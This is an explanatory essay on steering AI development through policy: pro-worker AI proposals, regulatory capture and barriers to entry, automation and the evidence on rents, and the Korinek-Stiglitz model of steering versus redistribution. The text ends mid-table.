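# Steering new technology by regulation: worker-friendly innovation, suppressed invention and the protection of established firms

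## What steering a technology means, and why it is disputed

Steering a technology means using taxes, public spending or rules to change which forms of the technology people develop and use. The idea is older than artificial intelligence, but AI has been its main subject since 2023. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their colleagues argue that firms put too much effort into AI that replaces workers and too little into AI that makes workers more capable, and that governments can shift the balance. Critics answer that officials cannot tell in advance which uses will help workers, and that rules delay useful inventions and often protect large firms from newcomers.

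### Pace and direction

The pace of innovation is how much new technology an economy produces in a given time. Its direction is the mix of technologies produced, for instance how much of the new technology does work that people used to do and how much gives them new work. A government changes the pace if it doubles every research grant, and the direction if it moves grants from driverless cars to diagnostic tools for mechanics.

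For taxi drivers, the kind of technology a city adopts matters more than how quickly it arrives. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) looks at American taxi drivers and chauffeurs before and after apps such as Uber removed the need to know the streets. The number of drivers rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Driverless services such as Waymo, now spreading across American cities, could end the job.

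Real policies often affect both the pace and the direction of a technology. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (Brookings Institution, 2026) sorts proposals on AI and work into four groups, one of which it calls "brakes", which are measures that slow automation without discouraging firms from using AI in other ways. A brake also changes the direction of the technology, because uses that keep people in the job become relatively more attractive. A "buffer", such as more generous unemployment insurance, is not steering, because it supports the people who lose by the technology without changing the technology itself. Citizens seem to care about more than compensation for losses. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, draws on survey research in which people also have preferences about the pace, direction and terms of technological change. "Terms" here covers conditions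 on use, such as limits on how far an employer may monitor staff.

### Three aims that get confused

A government may regulate a new technology to help workers, to prevent harm to patients or customers, or to keep a market open to new firms. Supporters of a rule tend to claim that it serves more than one of these aims, and sometimes they are right. But a rule can also serve one aim while undermining another.

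One aim of steering technology is to help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues define "pro-worker" technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they say this is not the same as "socially desirable". Ride-hailing apps don't meet the definition because they made drivers' knowledge less valuable, but they also made travel easier for passengers and opened the job to almost anyone with a car, a phone and a licence. It is also possible to help workers without steering technology. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position, which can be done whatever technology is developed.

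Preventing harm is a different aim from steering a technology, although the same law may do both. In 2025 Illinois barred the use of AI in place of mental health professionals and community college teachers. Oregon stopped companies from advertising products under titles that belong to licensed nurses. Brookings counts such laws as ways of slowing automation but notes that concern for consumers clearly motivated some of them. A rule about titles keeps sellers from misleading patients but does little by itself to keep nurses employed.

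The third aim, open markets, can set one group of workers against another. American nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, can handle many diagnoses and treatments that were once reserved for doctors. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting them do more. Such licensing is meant to protect patients, but it also protects doctors from competition. Acemoglu and colleagues want lawmakers to watch for such barriers because they expect better tools to let more people do expert work. In a reply to their paper, the economist Joshua Gans points out that the workers who now hold the licences are unlikely to think this policy favours them.

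### Incumbents, entrants and barriers

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm that is new to it or trying to get in. A barrier to entry is a cost or legal requirement that falls only on entrants or that incumbents can bear more easily. Barriers matter even when no firm is trying to enter, because the possibility of entry restrains incumbents. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017), a manual for officials who review regulations, explains that if entry is hard, incumbents can raise prices without fearing that a rival will take their profits.

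Some barriers have nothing to do with government. Jet engines, for example, cost so much to develop that few firms try. When regulation creates a barrier, it often does so by imposing a fixed cost, which does not grow with the firm's sales, such as an audit that costs the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. If the firm also cannot get the money back when the venture fails, economists call the cost sunk. The OECD gives the example of clinical trials, where a company whose drug fails to win approval loses what it spent.

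Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts the regulation that governs it away from the public interest and toward its own. A barrier to entry does not prove capture. According to the OECD manual, rules may restrict competition because officials failed to foresee a side effect or because existing producers wanted the rules to hinder their rivals. The entrant faces the same obstacle either way, but the remedy differs. Better analysis may fix an oversight, but it will do little about a rule that restricts competition as its sponsors intended.

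### An invented case: testing AI alongside nurses

Suppose a health ministry requires developers of diagnostic AI tools to test how well each tool works alongside nurses before selling it. In each trial, one group of nurses diagnoses patients with the tool and another group does so without it. The developer may sell the tool only if the group using it does better.

A respectable reason for such a rule is that software that scores well on its own will not necessarily produce good results on a ward. Studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that some pairings of people and AI outperform either alone, while others do worse than the person or the machine would have done separately. The rule would probably also change what developers build. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, help direct AI research,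 and that economic models of the direction of technology seldom include them. A company whose tool must pass a test with nurses has reason to build one that shows the basis for its answers and flags uncertain ones, and less reason to build one that bypasses the nurse.

Such a trial could protect skilled work, but not reliably, because it measures diagnoses, not wages. A tool that lets a first-year nurse perform like one with twenty years' experience would pass easily, but it might also reduce what hospitals are willing to pay for experience. A tool accurate enough to work in a village clinic with no nurse on duty might never reach the market, because the trial doesn't measure how well it works alone.

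Trials also delay good tools. If a trial takes eighteen months and a good tool would catch 400 illnesses a year that staff now miss, waiting for the result means 600 missed illnesses. The ministry must weigh these against the harm that trials prevent by keeping bad tools off the wards, and nobody knows the size of that harm beforehand.

Suppose the trial costs $3 million. An incumbent that will sell the tool to 1,000 hospitals spends $3,000 per hospital. A start-up that expects 20 hospitals in its first year spends $150,000 per hospital, and it must raise the whole sum before it earns anything. Investors might still pay if they expect the firm to grow, so the rule shuts out only those start-ups that cannot persuade anyone to risk $3 million on a tool that may fail. If the ministry also exempts products already on sale, through a grandfather clause, the incumbent does not have to pay for trials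 of its existing tools.

All of this could happen even if the ministry thought only of patients. But an established firm that already runs trials with nurses would have good reason to support the rule, and perhaps to suggest a bigger trial.

### Taxes, public money and rules

The tools for steering technology fall into three types, which differ considerably in how they affect new firms. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that American oil refiners wanted limits on imports rather than cash from the treasury because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Help that any firm can claim attracts newcomers, while a legal limit can keep them out.

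Taxes and other price measures need not raise barriers to new firms. The leading proposal is to tax firms equally for hiring a worker and for buying equipment or software, on the argument that the American tax code now favours equipment and software. The amount owed would depend on the size of the firm, so a start-up with ten employees would pay tax on only ten. Such a tax could still raise barriers if it came with special exemptions or with paperwork that only a firm with a tax department can manage.

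Public money, which includes research grants, prizes and the government's own purchases, can be powerful where the state is a large customer. American public insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023. After a 2009 law offered hospitals payments for adopting electronic health records, and penalties for failing to, adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. Whether spending raises barriers depends on who may apply. The OECD lists subsidies that reach only some producers among the barriers that governments create. Singapore's competition authority, the CCCS, tells officials in its *Competition Impact Assessment Checklist* to look closely at any policy that involves buying from a restricted group of sellers. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that public funding can interfere with the competition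 that sorts good ideas from bad. They suggest open prize contests, on the model of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, instead of contracts written to a fixed specification.

Rules and licences carry the greatest risk to entrants, especially when a firm must satisfy them before its first sale. But some rules open markets, such as antitrust law, which restrains dominant firms, and reforms that let nurse practitioners treat more patients. Limits on workplace surveillance mainly bind the employers who use a product, whether the firm selling it is new or established. The OECD warns that rules that prescribe what firms must do, rather than what result they must achieve, are likely to hold back innovation.

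The nurse test shows how much the choice of family can matter. The ministry could keep the test but use public funds to pay for it for any developer who applies. Developers would still have a reason to design for nurses, and patients would still wait eighteen months, but taxpayers would pay the start-up's $150,000 per hospital. The policy would have about the same effect as before on what gets invented, but much less effect on who can compete.

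### Two traditions

The case for steering AI took its present form in *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson. In *Rebalancing AI*, a summary of the book's argument for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) attack what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology inevitably brings higher wages and shared prosperity. In September of that year, in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) turned the argument into five proposals for the US government: equal taxes on labour and machines, limits on workplace surveillance, more research money for tools that complement people, a federal centre of AI expertise, and advice from that centre on which tools public schools and health programmes should adopt. Their examples include nurses who use AI to take on more expert work.

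The suspicion of rules is older and comes from economists at the University of Chicago. Stigler's 1971 article argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits from it. The article made the idea of "regulatory capture" famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it. An admiring retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's faults. Sam Peltzman, a later Chicago economist, took the milder view that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms, as summarised in Conversable Economist (2022). His examples include American drug approval and the bank-safety rules passed in 2010, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

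The two traditions contradict each other less than their reputations suggest. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call for stronger antitrust enforcement and criticise licences that shelter incumbents. They are mainly concerned with what firms build, while Stigler was mainly concerned with who gets to sell it. In public argument, people often answer a claim about one of these questions with evidence about the other.

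### What evidence can decide

The dispute breaks up into narrower questions, and a person could reasonably say yes to some and no to others.

- Does a market left to itself produce too much automation? Gans insists on starting here. Economists justified action on fossil fuels by identifying a cost, pollution, that the price left out, and advocates of steering need to identify something comparable.
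- If it does, should governments change the technology, or let it run and compensate the losers? The answer depends partly on how well taxes and benefits can do the compensating.
- Do taxes, grants and rules really alter what inventors work on? Patents, drug trials and product launches before and after a change in policy can show this.
- Can officials tell beforehand which technologies will help workers? Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect depends on the economy and not on the technology, because automation can make a product so cheap that rising sales create more jobs than the machines remove. The advocates have run into a version of the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with the app through which Amazon manages its delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, and they cannot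 say which way of using it will win.
- Do the costs of a rule fall harder on small and new firms? Researchers can count entrants, compare market shares and follow investment.
- Did incumbents shape the rule? Market shares cannot settle this, since an incumbent may profit from a rule that it opposed. It takes records of who lobbied, what they asked for and what the final text gave them.

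## Why a market may produce too much automation

Many useful inventions hurt some workers. There is too much automation only if firms buy machines that are profitable for them but leave the country as a whole worse off. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson offer several reasons why that might happen. One is supported by a worked-out theory and 36 years of American data, while the others are closer to conjecture.

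### How a firm decides what to automate

The theory breaks production into tasks. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the example of a shirt company, which must decide whether people, software or robots will do the designing, knitting, accounting and selling. The company assigns each task to whichever does it at the lowest cost per unit of output.

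Suppose that in an hour a worker earns $20 and sews ten collars, while a machine costs $90 and sews sixty. A collar costs $2.00 by hand and $1.50 by machine, so the company automates. If the machine sewed only forty, each collar would cost $2.25 and the worker would keep the task, although the machine would still be four times as fast. A higher wage could then lead the company to automate without any change in the technology. At $25 an hour, a hand-sewn collar would cost $2.50, and even the slower machine would be cheaper.

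*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes three effects of new technology on workers. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect works against it. If a machine makes collars more cheaply, shirts become cheaper, sales rise and firms need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. Reinstatement occurs when new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always reduces labour's share of income, even when wages rise, and new tasks always increase it. They attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

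New tasks explain why two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income toward zero. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Autor's finding that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. After 1980, however, automation mostly took production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016.

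Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, give a formula for the net effect. For a group of workers who do not compete with other groups for tasks, and who earn no more than they could elsewhere, it comes to this:

change in the group's wage = (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines) ÷ λ

Lambda measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and the paper sets it at 0.5. If machines take 10 percent of a group's tasks and total output grows by 2 percent, the group's wage falls by the difference, 8 percent, divided by 0.5, or 16 percent. In practice some displaced workers move into tasks that other groups used to do, which spreads the loss.

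In a labour market of this kind, automation always raises total output and the average wage, even while some groups lose. Such a market might produce more inequality than voters want, but it would produce too much automation in the economist's sense only if it had a further fault.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. Four come from *Tasks At Work* (2025), a survey chapter by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Fredric Kong. The fifth type, "expertise-leveling" technology, lets people with less training do work that used to require more.

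| Type of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |
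| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for those already doing the work | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Expertise earns high pay only if it is scarce and useful for something people will buy. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to guard a crossing in three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

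A better tool for an existing job can therefore help or hurt the person who uses it. Say electricians with electric cable strippers finish their jobs twice as fast. If lower prices lead customers to order 30 percent more wiring, contractors will need 35 percent fewer hours of electricians' work. If customers order three times as much, contractors will need 50 percent more.

Expertise-leveling tools set some workers' interests against others'. Before the oximeter, measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood required someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to read the result. With an oximeter, which clips on a finger, a medical technician can do it alone. This helps the medical technician but may hurt the others, unless they have more demanding work to move on to.

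Only technology that creates new tasks avoids this problem, because nobody was earning a living from those tasks before. Fibre-optic networks needed people to plan, install and maintain them, and few knew how at first. New jobs don't always involve new tasks. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because the skills were already abundant or easy to pick up. They also acknowledge that most real technologies mix several of the five types.

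### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The paper illustrates the differences with three imaginary AI products for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000.

- The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* guides an untrained person through inspections and repairs by means of cameras and sensors on a hard hat. Its developers hope to replace that person with a robot eventually. Airlines would stop paying for certified skill they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.
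- The *AMT Assistant* (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for its technicians) works with a trained mechanic. It recommends tests, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics could take on rare and difficult faults, but novices could also do work that now goes to veterans.
- *AMT Liftoff* trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that skill is growing and almost nobody has it yet, so the newcomers take no one's job.

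Acemoglu and colleagues call only AMT Liftoff unequivocally pro-worker, and they admit that it "might" be "a relatively rare new technology". Even its advantage would fade, because in a few years the trainees will be the established spacecraft mechanics, and they may resent a new version that trains their rivals faster. The Automator would open better jobs to people who now earn less elsewhere. An airline choosing among the three would look for the one that cut the cost of keeping its aircraft flying, and would have little reason to consider these effects on workers.

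### When a profitable machine makes society poorer

A firm's interest can differ from society's when a job pays a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could get elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 30 for a task and could earn 20 in another job, and a machine could do the same task for 25. The firm gains 5 by buying the machine, but the worker loses 10 by moving to the other job, so society is 5 poorer. Counting resources instead of pay gives the same answer, because society has spent 25 on a machine to free a worker who produces only 20 elsewhere.

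The waste occurs only when the machine's cost lies between the two wages. If the machine costs 18, the firm gains 12, the worker still loses 10, and society gains 2. If it costs 31, the firm won't buy it. Acemoglu and Restrepo state the same condition for their whole model, in which automation is inefficient when the machine costs less than labour at the wage the firm must pay, but more than labour at the wage the same workers would earn on average in other tasks.

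Automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. Firms hire until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage, so the same worker adds about 30 in a job that pays 30 and about 20 in a job that pays 20. High wages already keep the number of good jobs too low, and automation lowers it further.

The argument holds only if the job pays 30 because of a true rent, which might come from a union contract, a licence that limits competition, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard and stay. If the extra 10 compensates the worker for dangerous or miserable work, society gains by giving the task to a machine that costs 25. If the worker has a rare talent that other employers want, the alternative wage is above 20.

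The result also depends on a wage that cannot fall. A worker who knew about the machine could offer to stay for 24. The firm would then save 6 instead of 5, the worker would lose 6 instead of 10, and nobody would waste 25 on a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their result fails when workers and firms bargain this well, but reply that part of the waste remains even if wages are only somewhat rigid. Real pay agreements usually cover many workers at once, which makes such private deals difficult.

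But if the rent comes from a licence, abolishing the licence would lower the wage to 20, and the firm would no longer want the machine. High pay and a moderately cheap machine are therefore a bad combination, but the argument doesn't establish which of the two a government should change.

### Did American firms automate the wrong jobs?

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on the period from 1980 to 2016. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. No official statistics show which workers lost tasks to machines, so they estimated the losses. For each of 49 industries, they worked out how much of the fall in labour's share was associated with the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and they assigned that loss to the groups that had done the industry's routine work. Groups in the middle and lower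 middle of the wage scale had lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while workers with postgraduate degrees had lost few.

For every additional ten percentage points of tasks a group lost, its average wage fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups, after adjusting for education, sex and changes in the mix of industries.

To find how much of the pay loss came from lost rents, they compared pay within each group. People at the bottom of their group's pay range presumably earn no rents, so weaker demand alone would explain their losses. For every ten percentage points of tasks a group lost, pay near the bottom fell about 16 percent, while pay between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell 25 to 30 percent. Pay at the 99th percentile fell only about as much as pay near the bottom, which the theory predicts if machines could not yet do some of the best-paid tasks.

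The paper also measures rents more directly, using pay gaps between jobs for similar workers, the wages people lost after layoffs, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. These measures also show that the groups most exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could otherwise earn. Correcting for unpleasant work, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, lowered one of the estimates from 37 to 28 percent.

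This is good evidence that firms targeted well-paid jobs, though wage patterns do not directly show why managers bought machines. The authors attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, with 42 points coming from weaker demand and 10 from lost rents. In an MIT News article, *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Dizikes (2026) at one point attributes a fifth of the whole rise in inequality to lost rents, but they account for about a fifth of automation's share, or a tenth of the whole rise.

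The most important estimate for the case for steering is that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. That estimate depends heavily on how much money machines saved, which was assumed to be 30 percent in every industry. If a job pays 135 to a worker who could earn 100 elsewhere, automating it saves about 40 and destroys a rent of 35. In the simplest version of the model, nearly nine-tenths of the gain disappears. If the machine saved 60 percent, the gain would be 81 and the lost rent would cancel well under half of it. An AI system that does the job at a tiny fraction of the old cost could destroy the same rent and still leave society much richer in total.

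The data also end six years before ChatGPT's release, and the method assumes that machines took only routine tasks. Generative AI can do much non-routine work, so the 60 to 90 percent figure cannot be extended to it.

### Developers, dominant firms and the pursuit of AGI

Rents affect the firms that buy technology, but Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that the firms that build it have their own reasons to favour automation. Leading AI companies have learned to develop automation software and sell it to large businesses, and their staff, sales methods and revenue depend on that. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that past choices make it cheaper to continue in the same direction than to change. A tool that trains mechanics for new work might take years to develop and might compete with automation products that the company already sells.

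A few dominant firms could spread a preference for automation through the whole industry. Start-ups build on their platforms, sell to them, and often hope that one of them will buy the company. If the large firms earn their money from automation and from advertising based on personal data, an entrepreneur with a different idea will find fewer customers and fewer firms interested in buying the start-up. But more competition would change the direction of AI only if some customers wanted something else, because even rival developers would all sell automation to employers who want to cut payroll.

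The authors' last explanation is ideological. They argue that the field of AI has, from the start, put artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines that exceed all human capabilities, above every other goal. In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped for a close partnership between human brains and computers. Acemoglu told Axios (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*) that researchers never seriously pursued such ideas, and that a "replacing humans agenda" took hold instead. An ideology could move a great deal of research money, but it is less clear that it could keep investors away from profitable products for long unless they shared it. The authors also consider AGI distant, and if they are wrong, a company that neglects tools for mechanics may have forecast correctly.

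Acemoglu and colleagues offer no measurements to support these claims about developers. They write that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI investment goes to pro-worker uses, and they call their view of what firms adopt an "informal assessment". They also allow that pro-worker tools might be technically impossible for many firms, or less profitable. They expect the market to catch up eventually if developers are only slow to notice what customers want. In the Brookings abstract, the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the NBER version of the paper they only "may lead to underinvestment".

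### Young workers in jobs that AI can automate

The best-known evidence from the period of generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The study, first published in August 2025 and updated a year later, found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. (Earlier versions gave figures of 13 and 16 percent, using a different calculation that adjusted for how each firm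 was faring.) Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them into the exposed jobs, not because they laid more of them off.

Employment changes differed with the kind of AI use, which matters for the argument about direction. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data that classify requests by whether the AI takes over a task (automation) or helps the user with it (complementary use). In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent more. Complementary use had no reliable connection with employment in that age group, but it was associated with employment growth of about 2.4 percent among workers aged 41 to 49.

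Whether AI caused the gap remains in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and suggested the 2022 rise in interest rates as another possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but are not a good explanation for such a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August update supports them to some extent. After they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is still 18 percentage points. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

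Education is a more serious problem. When the authors compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18 points shrink to 9, and in another sample to about 6, which could be due to chance. They suggest that AI may have its effect through education, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. That is plausible, but so is a separate problem in the job market for graduates, such as the effect of the pandemic on their schooling. A large government survey also shows a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points against 13 in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, says that no single study can settle the matter.

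Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that there is too much automation. A firm that stops hiring junior bookkeepers because software has become far cheaper may be doing what is efficient for the economy. To identify waste, one would need to know how much more the people who weren't hired would have earned in those jobs than in their alternatives, and payroll totals don't include that. The comparison also complicates the story about developers, because the same product, Claude, takes over tasks in some occupations and assists people in others. Customers evidently make some of the choice between automation and assistance.

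### Is "pro-worker" a useful test?

Gans sees a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker technology, which is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so the more people a tool makes capable, the less each one's capability is worth. Capability and pay can still rise together, but only in special cases, such as when demand for spacecraft repair grows faster than the number of people who can do it.

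His comparison with education is a stronger objection. Teaching also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly, and universal schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could fairly answer that they call leveling technologies ambiguous, not harmful, and that they never equated "pro-worker" with "desirable". But a government that followed the strict definition would still prefer a tool for a few thousand spacecraft mechanics to one that let millions of badly paid people do better work.

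The paper does not keep to the strict definition. Its clearest real success is a voice chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for couriers with hearing impairments, who had been getting bad reviews because they could not phone customers. With the chatbot, their reviews became as good as other couriers' and their performance became better. The tool is admirable, but it is an example of leveling, because it let one group of workers do what another group could already do. The paper's example for teachers, an AI that suggests how to divide a class into groups, does not exist yet, and several of the claims for it are hedged with "might". Gans thinks it could just as easily let more people teach with less skill.

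Gans also complains that he can't connect the alleged market failures to the nine policies the authors recommend. For rents, the connection can be made. In the worked example, a subsidy of 6 for employing the worker would bring the firm's cost down to 24 and stop it from adopting the machine. But the subsidy belongs only in jobs that pay rents, and only where the machine's cost falls in the wasteful range, so it is narrower than a general push for pro-worker AI. The authors offer no comparable calculation for path dependence or ideology, and Gans's objection stands for both.

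In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson warned of "so-so automation", such as self-checkout machines that replace cashiers without working much better. Gans replied in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that firms take the trouble to adopt AI only where the gains are large, and that he had seen no evidence that they took a short-term view. The theory of rents does not depend on short-termism, since the firm that buys the machine for 25 is far-sighted and gains every year. Gans's point about the size of the gains is stronger, because lost rents matter less when savings are large.

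### Can inventors choose?

The economics writer Noah Smith questions a more basic assumption in Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu and Johnson write as if entrepreneurs could choose from a "menu of technologies" between machines that replace people and machines that give them new tasks. Smith found no case in the book in which a union or a government had pushed a company toward a different technology for the sake of workers. He also doubts that inventors know in advance which kind they are making. The telegraph put messengers out of work and created jobs for operators, and Smith asks how Acemoglu and Johnson know which effect was larger, other than by looking at whether wages later rose.

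Smith also disputes the evidence on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas that adopted them. Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere in which firms or industries that used more robots or other advanced machinery employed more people. These results can be partly reconciled. A firm that automates can grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut staff, so employment at that firm is a poor guide to employment nationally. A firm could also add workers while replacing its best-paid jobs with ordinary ones, which is the kind of loss the theory of rents describes. Still, the studies are evidence against a simple rule that robots reduce employment, and Smith is right that the overall effect remains unknown. He would rather use wage subsidies and stronger bargaining to raise labour's share of income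 after automation than have officials guess at the effects of machines that do not exist yet.

The evidence on rents does not answer his objection about the menu. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the arrival of new machines as given. In their model, a technology appears that could do certain tasks, and firms choose which of those tasks to automate. They therefore find a distortion in the use of existing inventions. The claim that companies invent the wrong things requires a further assumption, that developers notice what employers will pay for and direct their research accordingly. Developers probably do this to some extent, but wage data from 1980 to 2016 cannot show how strongly research responds.

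## When steering beats redistribution

Even if governments can influence what developers build, they may do better to let firms adopt whatever technology produces the most, then tax the people who gain and pay the people who lose. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, find that the less efficient a country's social safety net is, the more the country gains from steering. Their paper is theoretical, so it sets out what would have to be true for steering to be the better policy but cannot show that steering works in practice.

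### Two innovations and a tax

Suppose a country can develop only one of two innovations. Innovation A adds $14 billion a year to profits and takes $4 billion a year from wages. Innovation B adds $2 billion a year to profits and $6 billion a year to wages. A raises total income by $10 billion a year and B by $8 billion, so A is better if a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

But workers are usually poorer than the owners of businesses, and an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. If a dollar of wages counts for as much as *w* dollars of profit, A is worth 14 − 4*w* and B is worth 2 + 6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 1.2, and B is worth more when *w* is higher. When *w* is 1.5, B is worth 11 and A is worth 8.

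If the government can tax profits and pay the money to workers without losing any of it, it should choose A however much it cares about workers. Under A, it can transfer $10 billion a year from owners to workers. Workers then gain $6 billion, as they would under B, and owners gain $4 billion instead of $2 billion, so choosing B would lose $2 billion a year without making workers any better off.

In practice some money is lost, because taxes discourage work and investment and cost money to collect. If owners must give up $1.20 for every dollar that reaches workers, a transfer of 10 costs them 12, and A with the transfer ends up where B does. If redistribution costs more than that, B is better. The cost of 1.2 matches the weight on wages because a sensible government keeps redistributing until one more dollar for workers is worth what it costs the owners. The weight then reflects the wastefulness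 of the tax system as well as the government's sympathies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, an earlier paper by the two economists, adds that if redistribution is very costly, there may be no way to compensate the losers. With innovation A, compensation would be impossible only under an extremely bad tax system, in which owners gave up more than $3.50 for each dollar workers received.

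### The condition in symbols

The general model appears in a draft of the same paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021). Each person owns some factors of production, such as hours of skilled or unskilled labour, machines or land, and lives on what they earn. In the simplest case workers own all the labour and capitalists own all the capital. Competing firms pay each factor what the last unit of it adds to output, and they choose the technology that produces the most. Korinek and Stiglitz then imagine a planner who wants the greatest total well-being, and who can change the technology but cannot move money between people. The planner has found the best technology when

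Σᵢ θᵢ · u′ᵢ(cᵢ) · (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ) = 0

- *i* stands for a person, and Σ means adding up over everyone.
- θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to that person's well-being.
- u′ᵢ(cᵢ) is the well-being the person would get from one more dollar, given current consumption cᵢ.
- ℓᵢ is the list of factors the person owns.
- F is total output, and A is a setting of the technology, like the position of a dial. F_ℓA is the change in what each factor earns when the planner turns the dial slightly.

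The term in brackets is therefore the change in one person's income. The planner adjusts the technology until the weighted gains and losses cancel out. In the example of the two innovations, *w* is a worker's θ · u′ divided by an owner's.

Firms in a free market stop where F_A = 0, which means that a small turn of the dial no longer changes total output. A planner who could move money freely would stop there too. Real governments can move money, but at a cost. For them, a later draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), gives a condition that amounts to

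F_A = Σᵢ kᵢ · (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the extra income that is wasted when the government takes one more dollar from person *i*. It is positive for people who pay in and negative for people who receive benefits, because paying them a dollar less avoids some waste. If redistribution wastes nothing, every k is zero and steering has no purpose. If it does waste income, and turning the dial moves income from taxpayers to people who need support, the right-hand side is negative, and the government should turn the dial past the point where output begins to fall. It could do so by subsidizing some technologies or taxing others, such as robots.

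### How much output is worth giving up

In Korinek and Stiglitz's automation example, the dial is the share of tasks that machines do. Output is highest when this share equals capital's share of the economy's resources, and owners receive the same share of income. Suppose it is 40 percent. Putting lower levels of automation into their formula gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Total output | Wages | Owners' income |
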